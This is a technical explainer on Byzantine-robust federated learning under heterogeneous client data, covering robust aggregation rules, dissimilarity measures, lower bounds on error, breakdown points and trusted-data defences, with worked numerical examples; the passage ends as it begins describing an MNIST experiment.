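# The limits of Byzantine-robust federated learning when client data differ

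## What does Byzantine-robust federated learning try to do?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with its owners. The owners, or clients, may be a handful of hospitals or millions of phones. They send proposed changes to the model, called updates, to a central server that coordinates the training. Because the server doesn't see the clients' data, it cannot directly check that a client computed its update from real data. Byzantine-robust federated learning is the study of training methods that still produce an accurate model when some clients send false updates. "Byzantine" is a term from distributed computing for a component that may behave in any way.

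### One round of training

A model is a long list of numbers, its parameters, and training adjusts them to reduce a loss, which measures how badly the model fits the data. In the basic scheme, as Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, lay it out, each round has four steps:

1. The server sends the current parameters θ to every client.
2. Each honest client computes the gradient of its own loss at θ and sends it back. The gradient has one number per parameter: how steeply the loss rises as that parameter increases.
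3. The server combines the n gradients into a single one with an aggregation rule F.
4. The server takes a small step against the result. The new parameters are θ − γ·F(g₁, …, gₙ), where γ is the step size, or learning rate.

To save communication, clients in practical systems often take several local training steps before they reply, and then send parameters instead of a gradient. *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui, 2019) uses this approach. In step 3, the server must still combine n vectors, some of which may be false.

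The usual choice of F is the plain average, which a single client can ruin. Suppose a model has one parameter and four honest clients send 0.8, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.2, which average 1.0. If a fifth client sends −9, the average becomes −1, and the server takes a step of the same length in the opposite direction. The fifth client can make the average equal any value U by sending 5U − 4. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved a general version of this in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*. If the server uses any weighted sum in which every client has a nonzero weight, one client that knows the others' updates can force the output to be any vector it chooses.

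### Who the attackers are, and what counts as success

A Byzantine client may send anything. In the usual model, Byzantine clients can also collude and have complete knowledge of the system and the learning algorithm, as in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018). Few real attackers know this much, but researchers assume it because a guarantee against the worst case also covers milder ones, such as a phone with faulty memory. The model does require that the same clients stay Byzantine throughout training. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, showed that no algorithm can converge to the optimum if a different group can turn Byzantine in each round.

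Malice is only one possible cause of Byzantine failures. Blanchard and colleagues also listed stalled processes and "biases in the way the data samples are distributed among the processes", so a machine with unusual data counted as faulty. In later work on heterogeneous data, such a machine counts as honest, and its data should shape the model. Much of the difficulty in this field comes from this change in definition.

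The number of clients is n, the number of Byzantine ones is f, and their fraction f/n is δ. The server knows, or assumes, an upper limit on f, but it does not know which clients are Byzantine. Without attackers it would minimize the average loss over all n clients. That goal loses its meaning once some of the clients may invent their losses, so the standard aim is to minimize the honest loss, the average over the honest clients only:

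honest loss(θ) = (1/(n−f)) · Σ Lᵢ(θ), summed over the honest clients i,

where Lᵢ is the average loss of the model on client i's own data. For neural networks even the ordinary problem is too hard to solve exactly, and theorists settle for a point where the gradient of the honest loss is close to zero.

This is possible only if f is below n/2. Liu, Gupta and Vaidya (2021), in *Approximate Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Distributed Optimization*, proved that otherwise no deterministic algorithm can guarantee an answer within any fixed distance of the right one. Their example of distributed optimization, a group of people choosing where to meet, shows why. Suppose four people are on a long road. Two report that they are at kilometre 0 and two at kilometre 10, and up to two may be lying. The right meeting place is kilometre 0 if the first pair is honest and kilometre 10 if the second pair is.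 The reports are identical in both cases, so any choice is at least 5 km off in one of them. The liars can claim to be any distance away, so the error has no limit. An honest majority rules out this symmetry, but the right answer can still be unclear.

A model can have a low honest loss, and so good overall accuracy, and still contain a backdoor. In a backdoor attack, the attacker teaches the model to misbehave only on certain inputs, for example to misread a road sign that carries a particular sticker. If such inputs make up one in 10,000 of the honest clients' data, getting all of them wrong lowers accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points and hardly changes the honest loss. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) state in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* that their concern is the accuracy of the model as a whole, and they leave backdoors as a separate open problem.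 Most of the theory of Byzantine robustness also leaves them out, so its guarantees do not protect against an attacker who wants one specific error and lets the model work normally otherwise.

### The standard aggregation rules

The usual defence changes only step 3 of the training round, replacing the average with a robust aggregation rule, which limits how far a few false updates can move the result. Five such rules come up often.

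The coordinate-wise median takes each parameter separately and returns the middle of the n clients' values. For −9, 0.8, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.2, it returns 0.9. If the client that sent −9 sent any other number instead, the median would still be between 0.9 and 1.1.

The coordinate-wise trimmed mean also treats each parameter separately. It discards the f largest and f smallest values and averages the rest. With f = 1, it drops −9 and 1.2 and averages 0.8, 0.9 and 1.1 to get about 0.93. Both results are close to the honest average of 1.0, although the trimmed mean discards the honest value 1.2.

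Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues introduced, scores each update by summing the squared distances to its n − f − 2 closest neighbours, and returns the update with the lowest score. In the example, each score uses two neighbours. The scores of 0.9 and 1.1 are both 0.05, those of 0.8 and 1.2 are 0.10, and that of −9 is about 194. Krum therefore returns 0.9 or 1.1, depending on how it breaks the tie. If the score used the distances to all the other updates instead of only the closest ones, several Byzantine clients could send huge vectors to shift the centre of the group, and another could send a vector near that false centre, which Krum would then select.

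The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. The plain average minimizes the total *squared* distance, which is why a remote point shifts it so much. In one dimension the geometric median is the ordinary median, so here it gives 0.9 again. With many parameters it differs from the coordinate-wise median, which can take each parameter's value from a different client. Pillutla and colleagues brought the geometric median to federated learning partly for privacy. Many systems let the server see only the average of the updates, and a few such averages are enough to approximate the geometric median, with about three times as much communication as plain averaging. However, the method assumes a weaker threat model, in which clients may send corrupted updates but must follow the averaging protocol.

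Centered clipping, from Karimireddy and colleagues, begins with a guess v, normally the previous round's result, and shortens any update that lies more than a radius τ away from it:

new v = v + (1/n) · Σ (xᵢ − v) · min(1, τ/‖xᵢ − v‖),

where xᵢ is client i's update and ‖·‖ is ordinary distance. With v = 1 and τ = 0.5, the four honest numbers pass unchanged and their deviations cancel. The fifth client's deviation shrinks from −10 to −0.5, and the result is 0.9. Each client can move the guess by at most τ/n, here 0.1. No update is thrown out, but the outcome depends on a sensible starting guess and radius.

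Researchers still use these rules. The Center for Digital Trust (C4DT) at the Swiss university EPFL lists the trimmed mean, geometric median, Krum and centered clipping among the rules in ByzFL, a software library for testing such defences. The page was last edited in March 2026.

### Why honest updates should lie close together

All five rules work on the example because the honest numbers are close together and the false one is far away. The early theory relies on assumptions that keep honest values close. Blanchard and colleagues assume that every honest gradient is an independent, unbiased estimate of the same true gradient. Yin and colleagues assume that all the data come from one distribution and are split equally among the machines.

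Under that assumption, honest updates are close together because a gradient computed on k data points is an average of k independent terms, so its typical distance from the true gradient shrinks in proportion to 1/√k. A client with 10,000 examples has a tenth of the noise of a client with 100. With enough data, the honest updates form a tight cluster, and an update well outside it is very probably false. Ignoring a few honest clients also does little harm, since the others have data of the same kind. An attacker who wants to escape notice has to stay inside the cluster, which gets smaller as the honest clients have more data, so the attacker can do less damage. The assumption is close to true in a data centre, where an engineer shuffles one dataset and splits it among the machines.

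It is much less plausible for the phones and hospitals that federated learning is meant for. Suppose a keyboard app learns to predict the next word. One user writes mostly to colleagues about building permits, and another writes to school friends in a mixture of Spanish and English. The model should serve both, but their phones will compute quite different changes to it. Similarly, hospitals training a model to read chest X-rays might include a children's hospital and one that treats mostly retired miners. Such data are heterogeneous, or non-IID, meaning that different clients' data come from different distributions.

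More data does not solve this. Ten times as many messages from the bilingual teenager give a better estimate of that teenager's gradient, but that gradient still differs from the average. Karimireddy and colleagues note in their bucketing paper that larger batches of examples do not bring the clients' gradients closer together when the clients' data differ. *A Weighted Loss Approach to Robust Federated Learning under Data Heterogeneity* (2025) lists the median, the trimmed mean, the geometric median and Krum among the methods that rely heavily on homogeneous data, and describes their robustness without such data as unclear.

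### Measuring how much clients differ

To prove anything about heterogeneous clients, theorists need a number for how much they differ. The most common choice is G-gradient dissimilarity. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, define it by the condition that, at every θ,

(1/(n−f)) · Σ ‖∇Lᵢ(θ) − ∇L(θ)‖² ≤ G²,

where the sum runs over the honest clients, ∇Lᵢ is client i's gradient and ∇L is the honest average. In words, the variance of the honest gradients never exceeds G².

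The four honest numbers, 0.8, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.2, have an average of 1 and a variance of 0.025. Suppose instead that the honest clients have very different data and send −2, 0, 2 and 4. The average is still 1, but the variance is 5, two hundred times as large. If the clients' losses are parabolas of the same shape with different lowest points, changing θ shifts all four gradients by the same amount, so the variance is 5 everywhere and G² = 5 is large enough. If some parabolas are steeper than others, the gradients spread further apart as θ moves away from the lowest points, and no finite G is large enough. Some later work therefore uses a weaker condition, (G,B)-gradient dissimilarity, which lets the variance grow with the average gradient.

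In experiments, researchers usually create differences between clients' data by dividing a standard dataset among simulated clients with a Dirichlet distribution. The smaller the distribution's parameter α, the more lopsided each client's mix of classes.

### Measuring how good a rule is

G describes the clients. The robustness coefficient κ describes the aggregation rule. In the definition that Allouah and colleagues introduced in *Fixing by Mixing*, a rule F has coefficient κ if, for any n vectors and any choice of n − f of them as the honest ones,

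‖F(x₁, …, xₙ) − x̄‖² ≤ κ · (variance of the honest vectors),

where x̄ is the honest average. The rule may make an error, but the squared error can be at most κ times the honest variance. If all honest clients agree exactly, the rule must return what they agree on.

If one κ satisfies this condition, so does any larger κ, so the definition does not give each rule a single number. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses the smallest valid κ, which is the worst ratio of squared error to honest variance that any input can produce. This means that a single input can prove a lower limit on κ. Suppose the honest clients send 1, 1, 0 and 0 and the Byzantine client sends 0. Krum and the median both return 0, while the honest average is 0.5. The squared error and the honest variance are both 0.25, so κ is at least 1 for both rules when one client in five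 is Byzantine. (No rule can have a κ below f/(n−2f), which is 1/3 here.) An upper limit is harder to prove because it must hold for every input. The lowest that Bareilles and colleagues prove for Krum in this case is about 7.8, so the true value for Krum, one of the oldest rules, is known only to lie between 1 and about 7.8.

*Fixing by Mixing* proves a convergence theorem that combines the two measures. With smooth losses and full gradients, the squared gradient norm of the honest loss at the final model is at most 4κG² plus a term that shrinks to zero as training continues. A good rule makes κ small, but G depends on the clients' data, so the server can't control it.

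The median of the original five numbers, −9, 0.8, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.2, is 0.9. If the −9 is false, the honest average is 1.0, the median is off by 0.1, and the ratio of squared error to variance is 0.4. But the definition of κ allows any four of the five to be the honest ones. If the −9 came from an honest client with unusual data and the 1.2 came from a Byzantine client, the honest average is −1.55 and the median is off by 2.45. The ratio is then 0.32, slightly better than before, because the honest variance is much larger. Judged by κ, the median does about as well in both cases, although in the second it moves the model in the wrong direction.

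## Why can't the server tell an unusual honest client from an attacker?

No aggregation rule can determine whether the −9 in the five-client example is false, because the server receives the same five numbers either way. A slightly larger example shows how much error this makes unavoidable for any algorithm.

### Two situations with identical messages

Suppose ten clients train a model with a single parameter x. Each client's loss is ½(x − a)², which is lowest at x = a. Nine clients have a = 0, and the tenth behaves as if it had a = 10. When the server sends x, nine clients reply with the gradient x and the tenth replies with x − 10. The server knows that at most one client is Byzantine.

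If the tenth client is Byzantine, the honest loss is the average over the other nine, which is lowest at x = 0. If the tenth client is honest, the average includes all ten and is lowest at x = 1.

The attacker can keep up this pretence through every round without special skill, by inventing data and then following the training procedure correctly. In the keyboard example, it could write thousands of fake messages and compute genuine gradients from them. The server receives the same replies in both situations, so it ends up with the same x in both, and that x is wrong in at least one.

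| Server's answer | Squared error if the tenth client is Byzantine | Squared error if the tenth client is honest |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

The best compromise is 0.5. For any answer x, the two squared errors are x² and (x − 1)², and their average is (x − ½)² + ¼, so at least one squared error is 0.25 or more. Choosing at random doesn't help. A server that tosses a coin between 0 and 1 has an expected squared error of 0.5 in both situations.

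The limit applies to the worst case. A server that knew that 90% of such unusual clients were honest could answer 0.9, which would reduce the expected squared error to 0.09. But the clients' messages do not contain that probability, and an attacker who knew the policy could exploit it, since the squared error is 0.81 whenever the unusual client is lying.

Ignoring every unusual client is not a safe default, because losing real data can make the model much less accurate. Malkani (2026), in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, trained models on medical data from real hospitals, then repeated the training without the largest hospital and without any attack. The missing data alone lowered accuracy by 7.5 to 10.4 percentage points on images of skin lesions and by 15.0 to 19.1 points on heart-disease records. The excluded hospitals were the largest, not the most unusual, so excluding a small outlier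 may reduce accuracy less.

### From the example to a general limit

The size of the error depends on how much honest clients may differ. If the tenth client is honest, nine gradients are 1 away from the average and one is 9 away, so the variance of the honest gradients is (9·1 + 81)/10 = 9. If the tenth client is Byzantine, that variance is zero. A server that has only the upper bound G² = 9 on the variance cannot rule out either case.

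The server could rule out a larger lie, such as a = 11, because it would bring the variance to 10.89, above the permitted 9. G therefore limits how far an attacker can deviate and still pass for honest. *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy* (2026) notes that when G = 0, the honest clients' gradients all agree, so a Byzantine client cannot deviate without standing out.

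The same calculation works for any Byzantine fraction δ. Let a fraction δ of the clients have their lowest point at D and the rest at 0. The right answer is 0 if the clients at D are lying and δD if they are honest. Halfway between, the squared error is δ²D²/4. If the clients at D are honest, the variance is δ(1 − δ)D². Setting this equal to G² and substituting for D² gives

squared error = δG² / (4(1 − δ)).

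With δ = 0.1 and G² = 9, this is 0.9/3.6 = 0.25, as before. Because δ is below ½, the result always lies between δG²/4 and δG²/2, so the unavoidable squared error is δG² up to a constant factor.

Karimireddy and colleagues proved the general statement as Theorem III of their bucketing paper, where they write ζ² for G². For any optimization algorithm, there are n client losses, at least (1 − δ)n of them honest and with gradient variance at most ζ², for which the algorithm's answer has

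- an honest loss that exceeds the minimum by at least a constant times δζ²/μ, and
- a squared gradient norm of at least a constant times δζ².

The number μ is a minimum curvature, so each honest loss curves upward at least as sharply as the parabola μx²/2. Both bounds are on expected values, so they also cover algorithms that make random choices.

The proof uses the same two situations. A fraction δ of the clients have the loss μx²/2 − (ζ/√δ)x, and the others have μx²/2. Setting μ = 1, δ = 0.1 and ζ² = 10 gives the ten clients above, apart from a constant that does not affect the gradients. (The actual variance is 9, within the bound of 10.) The two possible optima are 0 and ζ√δ/μ. Halfway between them, the squared gradient is δζ²/4 and the excess loss is δζ²/(8μ). The paper's appendix has a 4 instead of the 8, which does not affect the theorem.

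The loss bound contains 1/μ because the two optima are further apart when the losses are flatter. If μ falls from 1 to 0.1 in the example, the optima move from 0 and 1 to 0 and 10, and the excess loss at the midpoint rises from 0.125 to 1.25.

### Why more computation does not help

In the ten-client example there is either one Byzantine client or none, so a server that knew the exact number could tell which case it faced. In a construction that Liu and colleagues use in a proof, knowing the number is not enough. Suppose that eight clients have their lowest point at 0, one at 10 and one at −10, and that the server knows exactly one of the ten is Byzantine. If it is the client at −10, the honest optimum is 10/9, or about 1.11. If it is the client at 10, the honest optimum is about −1.11. The server can do no better than answer 0, which gives a squared error of about 1.23 in either case.

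The attacker does more damage relative to the honest variance by placing its false value opposite the honest outlier. The honest variance is now 9.88, so the squared error is one eighth of that, up from one thirty-sixth in the earlier example. One eighth is also the lower limit on κ, f/(n − 2f), for these ten clients.

Liu and colleagues even assume that the server knows every client's complete loss function, true or invented, from the start. Training can never reveal more than this, since each gradient describes a loss function at only one point and more rounds only add more points. Longer training, a faster computer or a more elaborate aggregation rule cannot remove the limit, because the clients' replies contain no information about which loss functions are real.

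More data at each client does not give the server the information it needs either. *On the Gradient Heterogeneity Dynamics of Adversarially Robust Federated Regression* (Toso, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) studies regression where each honest client's data follow that client's own true parameters plus noise. The paper's bound on the squared gradient has one part that shrinks over the rounds of training and another that shrinks as clients use more examples per round. The remaining part is proportional to κ times the average squared distance between the honest clients' true parameters.

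The server can find the exact optimum only if the honest clients duplicate one another's information. *A Survey on Fault-tolerance in Distributed Optimization and Machine Learning* (2021) calls the precise condition 2f-redundancy. If f of the n clients may be attackers, any n − 2f honest clients must have the same optimum as all the honest clients together. With ten clients and one attacker, dropping any one of the nine honest clients must not move the optimum. Clients with identically distributed data meet the condition, but Liu and colleagues point out that data rarely meet it in practice.

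They therefore study an approximate version, in which dropping up to f honest clients may move the optimum by at most ε. No deterministic algorithm can guarantee an error below ε unless the clients meet a correspondingly stricter condition. In the example with 10 and −10, dropping the honest outlier moves the optimum from 1.11 to 0, so ε is 1.11, which equals the error the server could not avoid.

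Liu and colleagues also give an algorithm that guarantees an error of at most 2ε. It examines every group of n − f clients and picks the one whose optimum moves least when some members are dropped. With 100 clients and 20 attackers there are about 5 × 10²⁰ such groups, so nobody could run the algorithm. Even a server with unlimited computing power would get a guarantee of 2ε, not zero.

### A median can fail with no attacker present

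Robust rules also make errors unrelated to this limit. Karimireddy and colleagues give an example in which an odd number of clients each hold +1 or −1, in nearly equal numbers. Suppose all the clients are honest, and eleven hold +1 while ten hold −1. The average is 1/21, or about 0.05, but the median, the geometric median and Krum all return +1.

If these values are the lowest points of parabolas like those above, a server that uses the median will train the model to x = 1. The honest loss there is 0.95, compared with a minimum of 0.50. The ten clients at −1 have no influence, since the median would still be +1 if they all held −100.

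The three rules are designed to pick a value typical of the clients, but here no client is typical because every value is about 1 away from the average. Karimireddy and colleagues conclude that a rule must choose the honest clients about equally often, not just choose an honest one in each round. When the clients hold different classes of images, the same failure lowers accuracy on rare classes. An attacker can make it worse by copying one honest client, which Karimireddy and colleagues call a mimic attack.

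### Which difficulty can a better rule repair?

In the example with +1 and −1, the server has all the information it needs, and the plain average gives the right answer. The median discards that information, but a small change to the rule can recover it. Suppose the server puts the 21 clients into random pairs, with one left over, and averages each pair. Every pair with one +1 and one −1 then gives 0, and the median of the eleven results is 0 in more than 99.9% of the possible pairings. Karimireddy and colleagues propose this remedy, called bucketing, which averages updates in small random groups before applying a robust rule.

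The same remedy does not help in the example of the ten clients, where nine have their lowest point at 0 and one has it at 10. Four of the five pairs average 0 and the other averages 5, so the median is 0 with or without the pairing. That is correct if the tenth client is lying and wrong if it is honest. Other ways of mixing or weighting the updates may give a different answer, but each gives the same answer whether the tenth client is lying or honest.

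Karimireddy and colleagues regard the lack of a representative client as a flaw of existing defences that bucketing overcomes, and the resemblance between a "weird" honest client and an attacker as the more fundamental problem. A new defence that does much better than the median on heterogeneous data may therefore have repaired the median's flaw without making honest outliers any easier to tell from attackers. In *Robust Distributed Learning*, Allouah and colleagues later derived sharper limits by also letting the clients' losses differ in steepness.

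### What would outside information change?

To get past the limit, the server needs either a stronger assumption about the honest clients or information that does not come from the clients. The usual proposal is a small set of trusted data that the server collects itself. Suppose the server in the ten-client example could sample at random from the honest population. If the tenth client is honest, about one example in ten would be of its kind. A sample of 50 would miss that kind entirely only 0.5% of the time, so the server could tell the two situations apart.

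Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, turned this idea into a training method. In each round the server computes its own update from about 100 trusted examples. Each client's trust score is the cosine of the angle between its update and the server's, or zero if the cosine is negative. The server rescales every client's update to the length of the server's update, then averages them, weighted by trust score. In a test on handwritten digits, 60% of the clients colluded in an attack designed against this method. The model misclassified 4% of the test images, the same share as with plain averaging and no attackers. The clients all had data of the same kind, but the method still tolerated more attackers than the usual limit of one half, which holds only when the server has nothing besides the clients' messages.

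A server with a little trusted data can still benefit from training with clients. In *On Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transforms for Byzantine-Robust Optimization* (2026), training on 100 trusted images alone gave an accuracy of at most 28.7%. Federated training that used the same 100 images to check the clients' updates reached 89.4%, although 60% of the clients were training on false labels. A sample too small to train a good model can still be large enough to expose false updates, at least when the honest clients all have similar data, as they did in this test.

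When client data differ, the defense's performance depends heavily on whether the trusted sample includes the unusual data. Cao and colleagues tested this by increasing the share of one digit in the sample, while the clients held different mixes of digits. With a balanced sample and no attack, the error rate was 5%. When 80% of the sample was one digit, the error rate was 11% without an attack and 90% under an attack designed against the method. When the whole sample was one digit, the error rate was 80% even without an attack. *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning* (2026) reports a similar but milder effect for another method, whose accuracy fell when the trusted data lacked three of 100 image classes. The server's own update then points in the wrong direction for the missing classes.

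*Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that needs only an honest server and one honest client. The server tests each client's model on trusted data, sorts the models into a low-loss and a high-loss group, and averages the low-loss group. The method assumes that the server's data and the clients' data come from the same distribution. If they don't, an honest client whose data differ from the server's may well submit a model that has a high loss on the trusted data and is grouped with the attackers' models.

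Clients with rare data are the hardest to protect this way. If only one example in 1,000 is of the unusual kind, a random sample of 100 has about a 90% chance of containing none. The sample then gives the server no new information about such a client.

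## How many attackers can be tolerated, and how small can the error be?

The limit of δG² in the previous section applies only if the honest clients have a finite G, and in many ordinary problems they don't. When the honest clients' losses differ in steepness as well as in their lowest points, a server also cannot tolerate every Byzantine fraction below one half, although the limit seems to allow it. Allouah and colleagues address both problems in *Robust Distributed Learning*.

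### Why a single number G is not enough

G-gradient dissimilarity can fail even in least-squares regression, one of the simplest tasks in machine learning. Least-squares regression fits a model by minimizing the squared difference between its predictions and the true values. Allouah and colleagues show this failure with two honest clients that each hold one example. The model has one parameter, θ, and predicts θ times the input.

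The first client has input 1 and true value 0, so its loss is θ²/2 and its gradient is θ. The second has input 0 and true value 1. The model predicts 0 for that input whatever θ is, so the loss is always ½ and the gradient is always 0. The average gradient is θ/2 and the variance is θ²/4, so no fixed G² is large enough for every θ. The variance is 1 at θ = 2 and 10,000 at θ = 200.

The two losses differ in steepness because the inputs differ in size. In the same way, a hospital with larger measurements has a steeper loss than one with smaller measurements. (G,B)-gradient dissimilarity allows for this with a second term:

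(1/(n−f)) · Σ ‖∇Lᵢ(θ) − ∇L(θ)‖² ≤ G² + B²·‖∇L(θ)‖², at every θ.

In the two-client example, the variance θ²/4 equals the squared average gradient, so G = 0 and B = 1 satisfy the condition with equality.

G measures how much the honest clients disagree about where the optimum is. At the honest optimum the average gradient is zero, so the B term disappears and G² alone must bound the variance. B measures how much the clients differ in steepness. B can be zero if all the losses are parabolas of the same shape with different lowest points, and G can be zero if they are parabolas with the same lowest point but different shapes. In most problems both must be positive, and a larger B sometimes allows a smaller G.

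For convex losses, Allouah and colleagues show that G² can always be set to twice the variance at the honest optimum and B² to 2L_max/μ − 1, where L_max is the largest curvature of any honest client's loss and μ is the smallest curvature of the average loss. These values can be larger than necessary. In the example, L_max is 1 and μ is ½, so the formula gives B² = 3, although B² = 1 is enough.

### The breakdown point

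The breakdown point is the Byzantine fraction at or above which no algorithm can guarantee a bounded error. Allouah and colleagues prove that it falls as B grows. Suppose that the average honest loss is smooth and has curvature of at least μ, and that the honest clients satisfy (G,B)-gradient dissimilarity with G above zero. An algorithm can guarantee that the honest loss ends within ε of its minimum only if

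f/n < 1/(2 + B²) and ε ≥ (1/(8μ)) · f/(n − (2 + B²)f) · G².

The breakdown point is the usual one half when B = 0. It falls to one third when B² = 1, one quarter when B² = 2 and one tenth when B² = 8. The table gives the factor f/(n − (2 + B²)f) for 20 clients.

| Byzantine clients out of 20 | Factor if B² = 0 | Factor if B² = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.21 | 0.38 |
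| 4 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.50 | no guarantee possible |

The difference in steepness hardly matters with one attacker, but with four it triples the unavoidable error. With five attackers, the error can be arbitrarily large.

The theorem gives the limit for the worst problem that satisfies the condition for a given G and B. A particular group of clients with B² = 2 may tolerate a fraction of attackers above 1/4, but nobody can guarantee this from G and B alone.

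### How the error becomes unlimited

The proof uses three groups of clients and two possible sets of honest ones. For 20 clients, four of them Byzantine, with G = 3, B² = 2 and μ = 1, the construction has these losses:

| Number of clients | Loss | Gradient | Lowest point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3(θ − 4)²/2 | 3(θ − 4) | 4 |
| 12 | θ²/6 | θ/3 | 0 |
| 4 | 3θ²/2 | 3θ | 0 |

Either the first four or the last four clients are Byzantine, and the server cannot tell which. The twelve clients in the middle row are honest in both cases, and their losses are fairly flat. If the last four are Byzantine, the average honest gradient is θ − 3 and the optimum is 3. If the first four are, the average honest gradient is θ and the optimum is 0. The best compromise is 1.5, where the honest loss exceeds its minimum by 1.125 in both cases, which equals the bound in the theorem.

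The first group cannot move its lowest point further away without breaking the condition on G and B. At θ = 0, its four clients send −12 and the twelve flat ones send 0. If all of these are honest, the average gradient is −3 and the variance is 27, which is exactly the limit of 9 + 2·9. If the four sent −g instead, the average would be −g/4 and the variance 3g²/16, or 3(g/4)². The condition permits a variance of at most G² + B²(g/4)² = 9 + 2(g/4)², so (g/4)² can be at most 9 and g at most 12.

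With five Byzantine clients, this limit disappears. The honest clients now consist of five that send −g and ten that have flat losses and send about 0. Their average is −g/3 and their variance is 2g²/9, which is twice the squared average. The B² term therefore covers all of the variance, however large g is.

The two optima can then be any distance apart. Let five clients have the loss 3(θ − z)²/2, ten have θ²/(2K) and five have 3θ²/2, with z² = 0.75K. A larger K flattens the ten losses and moves z further from 0, while G = 3 and B² = 2 remain valid. The unavoidable excess loss is about 112 when K = 1,200 (z = 30) and about 11,250 when K = 120,000 (z = 300).

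For any n and f, the variance in this situation is (n − 2f)/f times the squared average gradient. The B² term is at least this large when B² ≥ (n − 2f)/f, or equivalently when f/n ≥ 1/(2 + B²).

The fifteen honest clients outnumber the five attackers, but ten of the fifteen have losses so flat that moving θ from 0 to 30 barely changes them. Only the other five honest clients and the five attackers have a strong influence on the optimum, so half of the influential clients may be lying. The server is therefore in the same position as the four people choosing a meeting place on the road.

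### What training can guarantee

Allouah and colleagues also prove an upper bound for the ordinary training loop, with full gradients and a robust aggregation rule in place of the average. It follows from what happens in one round. If the rule has coefficient κ, its squared error is at most κ times the honest variance, and so at most

κG² + κB²·‖∇L(θ)‖².

With step size 1/L, where L is the largest curvature of the average honest loss, a step is certain to lower that loss if the squared error is smaller than the squared gradient. This holds as long as the squared gradient is above κG²/(1 − κB²). Over T rounds, the average squared gradient is at most this value plus a term that shrinks in proportion to 1/T. If the loss also has curvature of at least μ, the excess loss after long training is at most

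κG² / (2μ(1 − κB²)).

The guarantee requires κB² < 1. Otherwise, however far the model is from the optimum, the rule's error could be as large as the gradient, and the model might never get closer. The more clients differ in steepness, therefore, the more accurate the rule must be.

Training also slows down as κB² approaches 1. The bound multiplies the rate of progress by 1 − κB², so it allows ten times as many rounds at κB² = 0.9 as at κB² = 0. Allouah and colleagues also saw a slowdown in their experiments, but they leave open whether every method must slow down.

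How closely this upper bound matches the lower one depends on how small κ can be. *Fixing by Mixing*, by Allouah and colleagues, states that κ can be no smaller than f/(n − 2f). This limit follows from an example with n numbers, where n − f of them are 0 and the other f are 1.

- If the honest clients are the ones that sent 0, their variance is zero, so the rule must return 0.
- The honest clients could also be the f that sent 1 and n − 2f of those that sent 0. Their average is f/(n − f) and their variance is f(n − 2f)/(n − f)².

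The rule returns 0 in both cases. In the second case, its squared error is f²/(n − f)², which is f/(n − 2f) times the variance.

If a rule attained this smallest κ, the condition κB² < 1 would become f/n < 1/(2 + B²), which is the breakdown point. The guaranteed excess loss would be

(1/(2μ)) · f/(n − (2 + B²)f) · G²,

only four times the lower bound. With such a rule, ordinary gradient descent would be nearly as good as any algorithm could be.

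### Has any rule reached the smallest κ?

In 2023 Allouah and colleagues knew of no rule that achieves the minimum coefficient, f/(n − 2f). The closest they had was nearest-neighbor mixing (NNM), which replaces each update with the average of the n − f updates closest to it before a robust rule combines them. *Fixing by Mixing* proves that NNM changes a rule's coefficient from κ to at most 8f(κ + 1)/(n − f). Even if the original rule had the smallest possible κ, this bound would be 8f/(n − 2f), eight times the minimum.

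Theorists describe NNM as order-optimal because its constant factor of eight does not change the order of the error when attackers are few. But the factor reduces the number of attackers that the proof covers. With κ = 8f/(n − 2f), the condition κB² < 1 requires f/n < 1/(2 + 8B²). For B² = 2, the proof requires that fewer than one client in 18 be an attacker, while the breakdown point is one in four.

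In February 2026, Bareilles and colleagues studied another candidate, MultiKrum, which averages the m updates with the lowest Krum scores instead of returning only the best one. Their strongest guarantee is for m = n − f. With this m, suppose f clients send −1, f send a number just below 1, and the rest send 0. If more than a third of the clients send 0, MultiKrum discards the −1s and returns about f/(n − f). But if the clients near 1 are Byzantine, the average of the honest updates is −f/(n − f). The squared error is then 4f/(n − 2f) times the honest variance, so MultiKrum's κ is at least four times the minimum whenever n > 3f.

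The gap is larger in the proven results. The next table compares upper limits on κ for 20 clients with one attacker. The limits for the median and the trimmed mean use formulas from *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (Shi, Peng and colleagues, 2025). The limits for Krum and MultiKrum come from Bareilles and colleagues. The last column gives the value that B² must stay below for the convergence proof to apply.

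| Rule | Proved upper limit on κ | B² must be below |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest κ that any rule could have | 0.06 | 18 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.35 | 2.8 |
| NNM, then trimmed mean | 0.57 | 1.8 |
| MultiKrum (m = 19) | 1.92 | 0.52 |
| Coordinate-wise or geometric median | 4.46 | 0.22 |
| Krum | 6.15 | 0.16 |

For B² = 2, only the trimmed mean has a guarantee against one attacker. With two attackers, its upper bound on κ rises to 0.84, which is too high for the guarantee to hold. The breakdown point shows that five attackers cannot be tolerated, but these results do not settle whether two, three or four can be.

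Some of this gap may come from loose proofs. Bareilles and colleagues leave open the exact coefficients of the trimmed mean and both medians. For MultiKrum, however, a better proof cannot lower κ below 4f/(n − 2f), so with B² = 2 this convergence theorem can never cover two attackers out of 20.

### Does the theory match what happens in training?

Allouah and colleagues tested the breakdown point on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. Ten honest clients each held images of a different digit, and between one and nine Byzantine clients joined them. The model was logistic regression, a linear classifier. The Byzantine clients used sign flipping, which reverses the direction of the gradient. The server applied NNM and then one of the trimmed mean, Krum, the coordinate-wise median or the geometric median.

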